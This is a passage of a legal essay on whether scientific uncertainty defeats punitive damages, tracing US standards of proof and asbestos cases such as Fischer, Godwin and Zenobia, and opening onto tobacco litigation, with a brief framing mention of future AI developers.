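# Scientific uncertainty as a defence to punitive damages, from asbestos to artificial intelligence

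## What a plaintiff must prove to win punitive damages

Punitive damages are money that an American civil court makes a defendant pay, beyond the plaintiff's losses, to punish serious wrongdoing and deter others from it. Makers of asbestos, cigarettes, drugs and chemicals have often defended themselves against punitive damages by pointing to scientific uncertainty. They have argued that when they sold the product, its danger was unknown, unproven or honestly disputed among experts, and that no jury should punish a company for ignoring something nobody had established. Plaintiffs have responded by citing the companies' own files. Developers of artificial intelligence may one day make the same argument, since experts disagree widely about the chance that advanced AI will cause mass death or a permanent loss of human control. How well the argument works depends on what a plaintiff must prove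 and the standard of proof required.

### Compensation and punishment

Compensatory damages cover the plaintiff's losses, such as medical bills, lost earnings and pain. Many courts start their analysis of punitive damages from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American injury law. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, wrote the Restatement, which binds only courts that adopt it. Section 908(1), which Judge Popovich quoted in a Pennsylvania shooting case, defines punitive damages as damages, other than compensatory or nominal (token) damages, awarded against a person "to punish him for his outrageous conduct".

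*Punitive Damages Awards in Strict Products Liability Litigation* (1981), a comment in the Ohio State Law Journal, explains that a plaintiff must first establish that the defendant owes compensation, and then show something worse than merely committing a civil wrong. One of its two main examples is *Gryc v. Dayton-Hudson* (1980), in which a four-year-old reached across a stove and her pyjama top caught fire. The jury awarded her $750,000 in compensation and another $1 million to punish the maker of the fabric, and the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld both sums. The maker knew how easily its cotton burned and had already faced six cases over the same material. *Gryc* is a useful baseline because the science left little room for dispute.

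### The state of mind that justifies punishment

LSU Law's *Punitive Damages* gives the usual rule that inadvertence, mistakes and errors of judgment are mere negligence, which is not enough for punitive damages. States differ on what is enough, with standards ranging from intent down to recklessness. A defendant acts with intent if it wants to injure someone or, under section 8A of the Restatement, if it knows that injury is substantially certain and goes ahead anyway. Intent is hard to prove in product cases because few companies want to hurt their customers, but most courts have not required it. The U.S. Supreme Court noted this in *Smith v. Wade* (1983), quoting section 908(2) of the Restatement, under which conduct may be outrageous because of the defendant's "evil motive or his reckless indifference to the rights of ...".

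Bexis, who blogs on drug and device litigation from the defence side, quotes the official comment on Section 500, which describes two kinds of recklessness. In the first, a person knows, or has reason to know, of facts that create a high degree of risk of physical harm, and deliberately proceeds "in conscious disregard of, or indifference to, that risk". In the second, the person knows, or has reason to know, the same facts but does not appreciate how high the risk is, although a reasonable person would.

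The strength of a scientific uncertainty defence depends heavily on which description a court accepts, and this varies by state. Managers who had worrying studies on file but sincerely read them as inconclusive did not consciously disregard a high risk, because they did not believe there was one. They may still fit the second description if a reasonable manager would have been alarmed. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court, in a 1991 decision that Bexis quotes, treated conscious indifference to a known risk as the more culpable of the two states of mind and the closer to an intentional act. The Arkansas legislature, by contrast, included the words "knew or ought to have known" in part of its test.

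California's legislature chose a demanding version. Under the statute, which Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3294* reproduces, the plaintiff must prove "oppression, fraud, or malice" by clear and convincing evidence, meaning proof that makes a fact highly probable. The definitions are these:

- Malice is either conduct that the defendant intends to cause injury, or "despicable conduct" carried on with "a willful and conscious disregard of the rights or safety of others".
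- Oppression is also "despicable conduct", of a kind that inflicts cruel and unjust hardship on someone whose rights the defendant consciously disregards.
- Fraud means deliberately misstating or hiding an important fact that the defendant knows, in order to deprive someone of property or legal rights or to injure them in some other way.

Each of these requires actual awareness on the defendant's part, so none covers a company that merely should have known. Awareness is not always enough, either. Justia's *CACI No. 3946. Punitive Damages*, a page of notes to California's standard jury instructions, cites a 1994 California Supreme Court ruling that, without intent to injure, a plaintiff must prove both conscious disregard and despicable conduct.

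In the newest development, by contrast, Hawaii's highest court adopted language from a draft of the third Restatement in *Guieb v. Guieb*, a dispute between two brothers over muffler-repair shops (American Law Institute, *Supreme Court of Hawai’i Adopts Draft § 39 of the Restatement*, 2025). A plaintiff there must now show, by clear and convincing evidence, that the defendant intended harm, recklessly disregarded a substantial risk of it, or "otherwise acted in an outrageous or malicious manner". The court meant that last phrase to cover some defendants who neither intended harm nor were reckless. It is unclear how the phrase would apply to a company that honestly doubted its product was dangerous.

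### Cause, knowledge and disregard

A claim for punishment over a dangerous product raises three factual questions that are easy to blur. Did the product cause the harm? Did the defendant know of the danger at the time? And did it disregard the danger? The plaintiff has to show only that the product more likely than not caused the harm, but she has to prove knowledge and disregard by clear and convincing evidence. Section 3294 folds knowledge and disregard into the single word "malice". They are still distinct, as the definition of conscious disregard in the California Court of Appeal's *Echeverria v. Johnson & Johnson* (2019) makes plain: the defendant "is aware of the probable dangerous consequences" of its conduct and "willfully fails to avoid" them. (How probable the consequences must be is a dispute of its own.)

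A plaintiff must prove both general causation, that the product can cause the disease at all, and specific causation, that it caused the plaintiff's own disease. Uncertainty about either can defeat the entire case. But the plaintiff only has to show that causation is more likely than not, and so can win even when considerable uncertainty remains. An expert witness in *Echeverria* gave the jury an example in which 4 percent of the general population develops a cancer, compared with 6 percent of people with a certain exposure. The relative risk is 6 divided by 4, or 1.5. Of every six cancers among the exposed, four would have occurred anyway, so the chance that the exposure caused any particular one is about a third. In general, if exposure only adds cases to those that would have occurred anyway, the chance for a relative risk R is (R − 1)/R, which exceeds one half only when R is greater than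 2.

That is why a federal appeals court, in a 1995 case about the drug Bendectin, required a relative risk above 2 from plaintiffs whose only evidence of causation was population statistics. Several other courts have let plaintiffs combine a lower relative risk with other evidence, such as heavy exposure or the exclusion of other known causes. Under either approach, a jury can properly find causation while thinking there is a 40 percent chance that the product did not cause the injury.

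Experts on causation may use any science available by the time of trial, but the jury must judge the defendant's knowledge and state of mind at the time it acted. A study published after the plaintiff falls ill may therefore help her prove what made her ill. In *Echeverria*, however, the California Court of Appeal held that such later science did not support an inference of malice before the injury.

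The plaintiff must also prove something different. The clear and convincing standard applies to the defendant's state of mind, and the underlying science may be much less certain. If a company's chief scientist wrote to the board that the product probably causes cancer, that memo could make it highly probable that the company knew of a serious danger, even if outside experts were divided that year. Conversely, a product may turn out to be lethal when nothing in the files suggests that anyone in the company believed it was. In California, an officer, director or managing agent must have had the knowledge and disregard. Other states have similar rules, although the Ohio State comment reported in 1981 that most states then held a company liable for punitive damages for the wanton misconduct of any employee acting within the scope of the job.

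Disregard concerns what the company did with its knowledge. Besides corporate knowledge of the danger, the comment found that the cases repeatedly involved earlier injuries to other people, delay in fixing the product or warning about it, and affordable alternative designs. Scientific uncertainty is sometimes a good reason for delay. A company that pays for a proper study, holds off on a warning until the result is in, and publishes that result has a far better case than one that has the same incomplete evidence and does nothing. A jury may think both companies waited too long but find only the second company's conduct despicable.

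A plaintiff can therefore prove causation and still be denied punitive damages. *Punitive Damages in Each State* describes a 2005 Alaska Supreme Court decision, *Reust v. Alaska Petroleum Contractors*, under which evidence that proves the underlying claim on the ordinary standard does not justify punitive damages unless the plaintiff also proves outrageous conduct on the higher standard. In *Echeverria*, a dispute over talcum powder, the court similarly held that a jury could reasonably find negligence but not malice on the same evidence. The negligence verdict did not stand, however, because the court also upheld an order for a new trial.

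### What was knowable and what the defendant knew

Lawyers use "state of the art" to mean what was known, or could have been known, from the best science available when the defendant sold the product. The term comes up mainly in arguments over compensation. In a claim for negligent failure to warn, the jury asks what a reasonably prudent manufacturer would have known and done, so it can hold a company liable for risks the company never learned about. The defendant is not liable if the risk was, in the Court of Appeal's phrase, "unknown or unknowable" in light of prevailing scientific and medical knowledge. An isolated report of a possible link between a drug and an injury may not create a duty to warn, but a series of studies that point the same way may well do so, even if they don't settle the matter.

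Some claims require the plaintiff to prove even less. In California, strict liability for failure to warn extends to potential risks, while negligence covers only likely dangers. Under section 402A of the Restatement, the seller of a defective and unreasonably dangerous product is liable even if it "has exercised all possible care".

In a state like California, a plaintiff seeking punitive damages must prove that the company was aware of the danger, not just that it could have been. If nobody could have discovered the danger when the company sold the product, the state of the art defeats a negligence claim and also rules out conscious disregard. If the danger was in the medical journals but nobody at the company read them, the company owes compensation, because a reasonable maker would have read them, but not punitive damages, because it was unaware of the danger. If the company's own laboratory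 found the danger years before the journals reported it, the state of published science is hardly a defence, since the jury is deciding what this defendant knew. Section 500 is a little less strict, because a person who merely "has reason to know" the relevant facts can be reckless under it, and a company with alarming data in its files will struggle to argue that it had no reason to know.

### The standard of proof at each stage of a case

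Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye (2020), writing for the California Supreme Court in *Conservatorship of the Person of O.B.*, placed clear and convincing evidence between the ordinary civil standard, which requires only that a fact be more probable than not, and proof beyond reasonable doubt. She attached no percentage to it. Under California's standard jury instruction, the party must persuade jurors "that it is highly probable that the fact is true". A footnote in the opinion records a stricter description from earlier case law, evidence "so clear as to leave no substantial doubt". The difference could matter a great deal to a company that relies on scientific uncertainty as its defence, because a juror can have a substantial doubt about whether the managers knew of the danger and still think it highly probable that they did.

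The standard also applies when a judge decides whether a jury will hear the claim. Before trial, a defendant can ask for summary judgment, a ruling that there is no genuine factual dispute to try. In *Anderson v. Liberty Lobby* (1986), a lobbying group and its founder sued for libel after a magazine portrayed them as neo-Nazis. As public figures, they had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the defendants acted with "actual malice", which in libel law means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. The appeals court held that the higher standard did not matter until trial. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. Justice White wrote that the judge must view the evidence "through the prism of the substantive evidentiary burden" and ask whether a reasonable jury could find actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. The judge may not weigh the evidence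 or decide who is telling the truth, and must draw justifiable inferences in favour of the party opposing summary judgment.

Justice Brennan fairly complained in dissent that he could not see what a trial judge was supposed to do with this instruction. Deciding whether a jury could find evidence "clear and convincing" looks very much like weighing it. The ruling interprets the federal rule on summary judgment, so state courts are free to differ, but White's reasoning extends beyond libel to other claims with a heightened standard of proof. In a federal product case, an ambiguous internal memo might be enough to send negligence to a jury but not punitive damages. The plaintiffs in *Anderson* had also argued that a court should seldom grant summary judgment when the issue is the defendant's state of mind and a jury might disbelieve him. The Court did not accept that. An executive's sworn statement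 that he thought the science was unsettled can therefore help defeat a punitive damages claim before trial, if the plaintiff has little evidence against it.

After a verdict for the plaintiff, the company can ask for judgment notwithstanding the verdict, a ruling that no reasonable jury could have reached that result on the evidence. For punitive damages in California, the judge decides whether a reasonable jury could have found clear and convincing proof of malice.

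California law used to be unclear on how appeal courts should review findings that require clear and convincing evidence. Many courts repeated a line from a well-known treatise that the test "disappears" once the trial judge has ruled, so an appeal court needed only enough evidence to support an ordinary civil finding. *O.B.*, a case about a limited conservatorship over a young woman with autism, ended that approach. An appeal court must now ask whether the whole record contains substantial evidence from which a reasonable factfinder could have found the fact highly probable. Cantil-Sakauye listed punitive damages among the findings that require this level of proof. She also stressed that the appeal court must take the record in the light most favourable to the side that won, accept the factfinder's resolution of conflicting evidence, and not substitute its own view of the witnesses.

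Under those limits, a company that has lost before a jury cannot get the award overturned just by pointing to experts who took its side. It has to show that the evidence of its knowledge or disregard was too weak for any reasonable juror to find malice highly probable. The stricter review does not always change the outcome. In *Conservatorship of O.B.*, after the California Supreme Court sent the case back, the Court of Appeal reviewed the evidence again under the new test and found it sufficient.

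## Asbestos makers and the argument that nobody knew

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists heat, and American industry long used it to insulate pipes, boilers and furnaces. Breathing the dust can cause asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, as well as lung cancer and mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. Asbestosis takes ten to forty years to appear and lung cancer almost as long, so the lawsuits of the 1970s and 1980s concerned products sold decades earlier. By the time the Supreme Court of New Jersey decided *Fischer v. Johns-Manville Corp* (1986), injured workers had filed more than 30,000 suits, over 11,000 of which named Johns-Manville. The makers usually argued that nobody had known of the danger when they sold the product.

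### What medicine knew about insulation workers

The claim that nobody knew asbestos was dangerous was hard to believe, and the companies usually made a narrower one. The plaintiffs in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (Pashman, 1982) included pipefitters, power company workers and an electrician's widow, all of whom blamed finished asbestos products. The makers answered that American doctors had recognised a hazard from insulation only in the 1960s. Before then, they said, doctors believed that the danger was confined to asbestos textile mills, where workers breathed far more dust than shipyard workers did.

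The makers had a published study to support this argument. In 1946 Walter Fleischer and colleagues reported on a survey of men who installed asbestos pipe covering on ships, and concluded that the work was not dangerous. The study came up at trial when an insulation worker sued several makers, in a case the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania decided in 1985 as *Martin v. Johns-Manville Corp*. The worker's expert on occupational health, Thomas Mancuso, disagreed with Fleischer's conclusion but conceded that no report showing a risk of asbestosis to insulation workers was available until 1962 or 1963. He maintained that doctors who saw insulators with the disease had established the risk long before.

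Dust limits also reassured the industry. In 1946 the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, an association mainly of public health officials, began to publish limits for dust in workplaces. Its limit for asbestos was five million particles per cubic foot of air, counting dust of every kind. The limit was not lax by the standards of the time, judging by a comparison in the Supreme Court of Maryland's *ACandS, Inc. v. Godwin* (1995). Air at the limit did not look dusty, and courtrooms in a Rochester, New York, courthouse had held six to nine times as much dust in 1935. A company whose plant met the limit could say that health officials thought such air was safe.

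The evidence changed when the physician Irving Selikoff studied insulation workers directly. He spoke about his findings in 1964 and published the main study in December 1965. He and his colleagues examined 1,117 current and former members of two union locals in New York and Newark, and found evidence of asbestosis in almost half. The longer ago a man had first been exposed, the more likely he was to have the disease. Of 379 men who had started work 10 to 19 years earlier, more than half still had normal X-rays, and only nine had asbestosis worse than minimal. Of 392 who had started more than 20 years earlier, the great majority had visible disease. A survey of men with shorter careers could therefore have found very little, even if the trade was already dangerous.

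In a 1978 book, Selikoff and Douglas Lee wrote that by the early 1960s researchers had already reported the essential evidence, but "not yet in a fashion to be universally convincing". This supports both a plaintiff who argues that a careful company could have worked out the danger and a company that says it was honestly unconvinced.

### Compensation without proof of knowledge

In *Beshada*, Justice Pashman assumed that the makers' account of the history was true, and still refused to let them use it as a defence to strict liability. New Jersey courts treated the maker in such a case as if it had known of the danger, and then asked whether the product was reasonably safe without a warning. Pashman acknowledged that this imputed knowledge was a legal fiction.

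The makers argued that nobody can warn of an unknowable danger. Pashman agreed that failing to warn of such a danger is not unreasonable, but said that strict liability concerns the product, and the product was unsafe whatever its maker knew. He thought the makers and their customers should bear the cost of the injuries, because they had profited from asbestos and the sick workers were blameless. He also worried that in a trial over "knowability", each side would hire experts in the history of science to speculate about what researchers could have discovered in a given year, and that jurors might start asking whether the company was to blame.

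Pashman argued that the state of scientific knowledge was "partly determined by how much industry invests in safety research", whereas the makers treated it as outside their control. An industry that funds few studies can easily say later that no study had shown a danger, so its own choices may be part of the reason nobody knew.

The same court narrowed the ruling two years later in *Feldman v Lederle*, a suit over a tetracycline drug that had discoloured the plaintiff's teeth. The drug's maker claimed that nobody knew of this side effect when it wrote its warnings. Under the 1984 decision, a maker is presumed to have known of a danger unless it proves that even experts in the field could not have known of it. However, the Supreme Court of New Jersey was still refusing this defence in asbestos suits in 1986.

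California went the other way in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991). Carl Anderson had worked as an electrician at the Long Beach Naval Shipyard from 1941 to 1976, often near men who were removing or installing insulation. The trial judge excluded all state-of-the-art evidence. The companies then argued that it would be unfair to let Anderson claim failure to warn when they could not use their "obvious and only defense", and the judge barred the claim without giving reasons. The California Supreme Court, in an opinion by Justice Panelli, held that the evidence was admissible. It reasoned that a maker is strictly liable for failing to warn only of risks that it knew of or could have known of, since otherwise it would become the insurer of everyone who used its product.

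So an asbestos maker could owe compensation for an unknowable danger in New Jersey but not in California. Neither ruling depended on what the company's managers had actually believed. Anderson had agreed at trial not to seek punitive damages, and the New Jersey ruling addressed only whether the defence was available against strict liability.

### Why punishment made knowledge matter again

James Fischer sought punitive damages from Johns-Manville and a second asbestos supplier, Bell Asbestos Mines. From 1938 to 1942, and for a few months in 1945, he worked for a company that processed asbestos from both. He bagged the fibre and ground ore to make it, and nobody warned him about the dust. His lung disease appeared in 1977. At trial, he and his wife, Geneva, based their claim for compensation only on strict liability. The jury awarded $86,000 to him and $5,000 to her, and attributed 80 percent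 of the liability to Johns-Manville and 20 percent to Bell. It also awarded him $300,000 in punitive damages, $240,000 from Johns-Manville and $60,000 from Bell.

Johns-Manville argued that punitive damages could not be awarded in a strict liability case, because strict liability concerns a product and punitive damages concern conduct. On this view, a plaintiff who had chosen to prove only that a product was defective had no basis for asking a jury to punish anyone. Justice Clifford, writing for the Supreme Court of New Jersey, accepted the distinction but rejected the conclusion, reasoning that a plaintiff who does not have to prove fault is still free to prove it. Justice O'Hern, who wrote separately, saw a "strong doctrinal inconsistency" in allowing both.

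To win punitive damages, Fischer had to prove what Johns-Manville knew, which *Beshada* had made unnecessary for strict liability. In *Fischer v. Johns-Manville Corp* (1984), Judge Pressler of the New Jersey Superior Court's Appellate Division described the dispute as one about "actual knowledge" and not the state of the art. The New Jersey Supreme Court confirmed that evidence of a maker's knowledge, though irrelevant to strict liability in asbestos cases, was admissible on punitive damages.

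Clifford also gave an economic reason for treating a company more harshly if it knew its product was dangerous. Suppose two companies sell equally dangerous products, but only one knows of the danger. That company can predict the claims, add their cost to its price and carry on selling, while the other can't because it doesn't expect any claims. If both pay only compensation, the company that knew is better off, and punitive damages are meant to remove that advantage. On this reasoning, a company that honestly but wrongly thought its product safe should not pay them.

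Johns-Manville also worried that jurors in the 1980s might judge managers in the 1930s by modern standards. Clifford replied that New Jersey had allowed punitive damages since at least 1833, and that he could not imagine anyone in the 1940s finding the company's conduct less egregious. His answer seems right for concealment, which people disapproved of then too. It would be weaker if the complaint were only that managers had read an ambiguous study too optimistically.

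Seeking punitive damages could put a plaintiff's compensation at risk, because it made the manufacturer's knowledge relevant again. Schachtman Law's *Tort Law's Sleight of Hand*, a series by a defence lawyer, describes a New Jersey case in which the plaintiff wanted punitive damages and planned to present the full history. The manufacturer objected because *Beshada* barred it from presenting its own version. The plaintiff gave up the benefit of *Beshada*, tried the case in negligence, and lost on liability. This is a single anecdote from an opponent of the rule.

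### What the Johns-Manville papers proved

The evidence against Johns-Manville began with the company's own written answers, which the plaintiffs read to the jury. In them, the company admitted that by the early 1930s it knew of a link between asbestosis and work in mining, milling and manufacturing, at least for people who breathed high levels of nearly pure raw fibre over long periods. It also admitted knowing in the early 1940s that excessive amounts of asbestos were dangerous to industrial workers.

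These admissions fit the textile-mill defence closely, as they leave out insulators, electricians and everyone else who used finished products. The distinction did not help Johns-Manville against Fischer, because he had handled raw fibre and ground ore, the kind of work the company admitted it knew to be dangerous. The fact that he worked for a customer did little to help the company either. The Appellate Division thought Johns-Manville might have done something to protect its own employees decades earlier, but found that it had apparently done nothing to warn people like Fischer.

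Johns-Manville's internal records went back to 1933, when asbestos workers were already making claims. That November the executive committee of its board authorised the president to settle them. In December senior people from the company met officials of Raybestos-Manhattan, another large asbestos supplier, to discuss how the industry might reduce the risk to employees. The minutes record their view that "our past policy of keeping this matter confidential" should continue for now. This was evidence that senior people at both companies knew workers were getting sick, although settling a claim is not an admission that it is true.

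The next documents were letters to and from Sumner Simpson, the president of Raybestos, which Pressler described as perhaps the most damning. In October 1935 the editor of a trade magazine called *Asbestos*, a Miss Rossiter, wrote to Simpson about his earlier requests that she print nothing on asbestosis. She suggested that the time might have come for a positive article on the industry's efforts to reduce the risk. Simpson sent her letter to Vandiver Brown, the secretary of Johns-Manville, and commented that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". Brown agreed that "our interests are best served by having asbestosis receive the minimum of publicity". He added that if an article did appear, the editors should use American data, because a Dr Lanza had often told him that the disease was milder in North America than in England or South Africa. In 1941 Brown wrote to Simpson about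 a review of a book that apparently linked asbestos to lung disease. He had been in touch with Miss Rossiter and expected her to leave the review out.

The letters are strong evidence that two senior executives knew about asbestosis and wanted other people to hear less about it. They are much weaker evidence about insulation, because the quoted passages don't concern pipe coverers or any other users of finished products, and Brown may well have believed Lanza about the milder American cases. But the attempt to keep information from the trade hurts the defence, because it is difficult for a company to argue that the scientific literature had not yet alerted anyone when its own secretary was trying to keep a book review out of print.

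The plaintiffs also called the president of the Industrial Health Foundation, a research body that Johns-Manville had joined in 1936. From 1937 the Foundation sent its members a monthly digest of medical articles, which covered eleven articles from 1936 to 1941 on the serious harm asbestos did to the lungs. Such digests prove that information reached a company, but not that a manager read or believed it.

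Kenneth Smith, a physician who joined Johns-Manville in 1944 and later became medical director of its Canadian company, testified at a deposition that from the start of the job he saw people with asbestosis "on a regular and frequent basis". He said he often recommended moving them to work away from the dust. But most of Fischer's exposure had ended in 1942, so Smith's testimony bore directly only on Fischer's months of exposure in 1945.

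The proof against Bell was far thinner, consisting of one admission that the Canadian asbestos mining industry, including Bell, had generally known since the mid-1930s that prolonged exposure to high concentrations of fibre "was associated with possible health hazards". The New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division thought this enough to uphold the $60,000 award, and Bell later withdrew its appeal to the high court. A court that required clear and convincing evidence of Bell's own state of mind could easily have disagreed.

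### Martin and the danger to insulators

Joseph Martin's suit in Pennsylvania tested the defence on the facts most favourable to it. He had installed insulation from 1939 to 1978 and never worked for an asbestos manufacturer. The jury awarded him $67,000 in compensation, but the trial judge did not let it consider punitive damages. An intermediate appeal court ordered a new trial on that question. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania reversed that decision because it found Martin's evidence too weak to go to a jury.

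Martin argued that doctors had known since the 1930s that asbestos dust caused asbestosis, that the makers had access to the literature, and that none of them put a warning on its products before 1964. A witness from the Industrial Health Foundation confirmed that the foundation had sent several makers abstracts of medical articles. Justice Hutchinson thought this evidence might prove negligence, but that punitive damages also required a maker to have understood the risk to installers and gone ahead anyway, which he observed Martin had not even argued. He noted that before the 1960s doctors knew considerably more about the dangers in asbestos factories than about those facing installers. He reasoned that punitive damages exist to deter, and that they cannot deter someone from taking a risk he is unaware of.

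The evidence closest to proof of awareness was Mancuso's testimony about one company, Philip Carey, which hired him as a consultant from October 1962 to October 1963. In a September 1963 report, he told its executives that asbestos was a risk wherever it was present, including to pipefitters and boilermakers. He had also told them that insulation workers had minimal exposure but were still at risk. None of the other defendants had ever employed him, so his testimony could show what Philip Carey had been told, 24 years into Martin's career, but very little about what the others knew.

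Mancuso's advice had mattered much more in *Neal v. Carey Canadian Mines, Ltd* (1982), a suit in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania by people who had worked in Philip Carey's own factory. The judge upheld punitive damages because the company had not acted on Mancuso's recommendation to tell its employees that they might develop an asbestos-related condition. Hutchinson distinguished the case because those plaintiffs had made asbestos products, while Martin had installed them.

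Hutchinson's opinion has limited authority because only one other justice joined it. Two more agreed with the result but objected to his account of the law. They read earlier cases as saying that a defendant could deserve punishment for ignoring a risk so obvious that he must have been aware of it. Hutchinson himself allowed jurors to infer awareness from the size of the danger, because people are more likely to notice a risk when the possible harm is more serious.

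He also declined to require clear and convincing evidence. The makers defeated the claim under the ordinary standard of proof because Martin had so little evidence of what they had actually understood.

### Maryland's actual-knowledge rule

In *Owens-Illinois, Inc. v. Zenobia* (1992), Maryland's highest court, then called the Court of Appeals and now the Supreme Court, made the defendant's awareness an explicit requirement for punitive damages. Two men, Louis Dickerson and William Zenobia, claimed that makers had failed to warn of the dangers of their asbestos products. The court required proof of "actual malice", which normally means an evil motive, intent to injure, ill will or fraud. Because few manufacturers set out to hurt a particular customer, the court defined the equivalent in product cases as actual knowledge of the defect and deliberate disregard of the consequences. The plaintiff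 must prove both by clear and convincing evidence.

The rule requires the company to have had actual knowledge when the product left its control. "Constructive" or "substantial" knowledge, as the court called it, is not enough, nor is proof that the company should have known or was grossly negligent. However, someone who believes that a fact is probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it has actual knowledge of it, so a company cannot protect itself by cancelling a study because it expects bad news.

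The company must also have known of a danger to the relevant group of people. A later opinion published by the Maryland Courts lists among the state's rules that courts must "make risk distinctions" when they examine evidence of actual knowledge. Proof that a company knew asbestos endangered a narrow class of unprotected workers does not establish that it knew of a danger to people outside that class. The textile-mill argument, originally a point about medical history, thus became a rule of law.

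### Godwin, company by company

The rule's biggest test came from a consolidation of 8,555 asbestos actions in Baltimore. The trial ran from February to August 1992, and the jury decided six plaintiffs' cases in full along with issues common to all the others. Three of the six won compensation, all of them bystanders who had worked near asbestos insulation at a steelworks without handling it. The jury also set punitive damages as a multiple of each company's share of compensation. The multiple was 1.5 for Pittsburgh Corning, which made insulation, and 0.35 for Porter Hayden, which distributed and installed it. For the three winning plaintiffs, this came to about $2.85 million against Pittsburgh Corning and $666,000 against Porter Hayden. The same multiples could have applied to other plaintiffs in the consolidation. The trial judge had ruled out punitive damages against a third company, the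 insulation contractor ACandS.

The Supreme Court of Maryland reversed every award of punitive damages and upheld the ruling for ACandS. None of the companies disputed that the evidence showed it should have known of the danger. Each argued that the plaintiffs had not proved that it decided in bad faith to sell a product it knew was dangerous. The court examined each company's files separately.

The evidence against **Pittsburgh Corning** was the most damaging. Before entering the asbestos business in 1962, the company discussed the dangers with its supplier's chief chemist and collected medical articles, mostly about mining or textiles. In 1965 one of its engineers, Ronald Francis, returned from the supplier's English factory with a newspaper report of mesothelioma among factory workers, their spouses and people living nearby. He also reported the chemist's opinion that Pittsburgh Corning's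 dust levels were too high. The president refused to authorise an estimated $180,000 to enclose the machinery because the plant was not profitable. Francis testified that he was considered "an alarmist" because state inspectors had found the plant within the dust limit.

In 1966 Pittsburgh Corning's consulting physician, L.B. Grant, wrote a memorandum on the debate over Selikoff's study. A scientist at the U.S. Public Health Service had told him that its occupational health division did not consider Selikoff's claims scientifically based. This was real disagreement from outside the industry, and it helped the company a good deal. Grant also wrote that the most serious effect of the claims was the damage to customer and public relations. The plaintiffs called this bad faith, but the court saw it as an ordinary remark about publicity from a company that had some scientific support for its position.

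The position became harder to defend after that. At a 1967 industry meeting that Grant attended, W.C. Cooper of the University of California reported signs of asbestosis in about a quarter of the insulators he had examined, although their average exposure was below the dust limit. Pittsburgh Corning began to label its cartons in November 1968, with advice to avoid breathing the dust and to wear a respirator where ventilation was inadequate, but the label named no disease. A briefing memorandum of January 1969, apparently by Grant, told managers that the dust limit did not protect workers and that the most effective control would be to use a less hazardous material. The company kept making asbestos insulation until 1972.

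The court decided that this evidence "cuts both ways". It thought a jury could find that the company had been grossly negligent and that its warnings came too late and were meant only to limit its liability. But the plaintiffs had not shown by clear and convincing evidence that Pittsburgh Corning disbelieved its own advice that ventilation, wetting the material and respirators would keep users reasonably safe. Even in 1972, when the U.S. Secretary of Labor set the first permanent federal standard for asbestos dust, he wrote that nobody disputed that enough exposure was harmful, only what level was safe. The court also gave the company credit for a theory that its long fibres would settle quickly. The U.S. Navy had delayed its plan to stop buying the product so that researchers could test this theory, and they found that the product released significantly more fibre than the three others they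 tested.

This reading of the file is generous to the company, especially for the period after January 1969. A jury had found against the company, and another appeal court might have deferred to the jury, particularly under the kind of review that California adopted in 2020. Still, the court's reasoning shows how a company that knows its product is dangerous can avoid punitive damages if it may have believed that people could use the product safely.

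**Porter Hayden** carried out no tests, measured no dust and hired no industrial hygienists, saying that it relied on the manufacturers' expertise. It learned of the danger mostly from its own workers' compensation claims. One long-serving worker filed an asbestosis claim in 1956, and the company's insurer settled it. A sales official who later became Porter Hayden's president told a field superintendent to keep quiet about the settlement so that other workers would not file claims. The court held that reliance on manufacturers was no defence to compensatory damages but was relevant to punitive damages. The workers' compensation claims also came from installers, so they were not clear proof that Porter Hayden knew of a danger to bystanders, which these three plaintiffs needed to show.

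**ACandS** knew of many more sick installers. Between 1952 and January 1967, it and its parent company received 82 asbestosis claims. James Liddell, a former president, said he had thought the causal link was still under debate until he attended a scientific conference around the time of Selikoff's 1964 talk in New York. Around then the company told its installers to use respirators, and almost all of them objected. In August 1967 the parent company's insurance manager wrote that "none of us have seemingly been willing to meet it head on". The plaintiffs called his letter a smoking gun. The court noted that he went on to recommend X-rays and dust control, and concluded that the letter could fairly be read as showing that he believed a safe method existed.

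As with Porter Hayden, evidence that ACandS knew of the danger to installers did not establish that it knew of the danger to bystanders. Most of the installers who used its products were its own employees, and the workers' compensation system barred them from suing it. Punitive damages were therefore largely unavailable to the group whose danger ACandS understood best.

Maryland plaintiffs continued to fall short of the standard. In *Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp. v. Garrett* (1996), the state's highest court affirmed compensation for asbestos exposure but reversed the punitive award because there was no clear and convincing evidence of actual malice. In a case from its 1998 term, the Court of Special Appeals of Maryland concluded that a plaintiff's additional evidence of actual knowledge was also insufficient.

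The law firm Goldberg Segalla describes a suit against Burnham and Lennox in which a single exchange of letters led to different outcomes for the two defendants. The plaintiff was exposed to asbestos from 1970 to 1978. One witness had joined Burnham only in 1984 and could not say what the company had known before then, and the court found insufficient evidence that Burnham had appreciated the risk. But Lennox's managers had corresponded with a Johns-Manville official in January 1969, and the plaintiff could show that they were aware of reports linking asbestos to lung disease, so the court denied Lennox's motion.

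## Tobacco companies and the argument that the question was open

Researchers published strong evidence against smoking from 1950 onwards, so cigarette companies could not claim for long that nobody knew of a danger. They argued instead that the evidence had not settled the question. A plaintiff could rebut an asbestos maker's plea of ignorance by proving that its managers knew. The tobacco companies admitted knowing about the studies but disputed what they proved, so a plaintiff seeking punitive damages had to show that the companies did not believe their own public statements. Executives who honestly thought causation was unproven would have a reasonable answer to a charge of conscious disregard. Those who privately accepted the evidence were manufacturing doubt, which means promoting public uncertainty when the company's own staff hold a firmer view.

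### When scientists stopped disagreeing

Richard Boeken, a Marlboro smoker with lung cancer, sued Philip Morris in 2000 and won. Hastings (2005), in *Boeken v. Philip Morris Inc*, set out the history of the science for the California Court of Appeal, stating the facts in the light most favourable to the verdict for Boeken. In 1950 Richard Doll and Bradford Hill published statistics linking smoking to lung cancer, and an American team reached the same conclusion that year. The British health department was not convinced. Doll and Hill then began to follow 40,000 English doctors. They expected to wait five years, but after two years and 35 deaths from lung cancer they thought the result clear enough to publish. The American Cancer Society set out to disprove Doll with a study of 190,000 people, and in 1954 its scientists reported that he was right.

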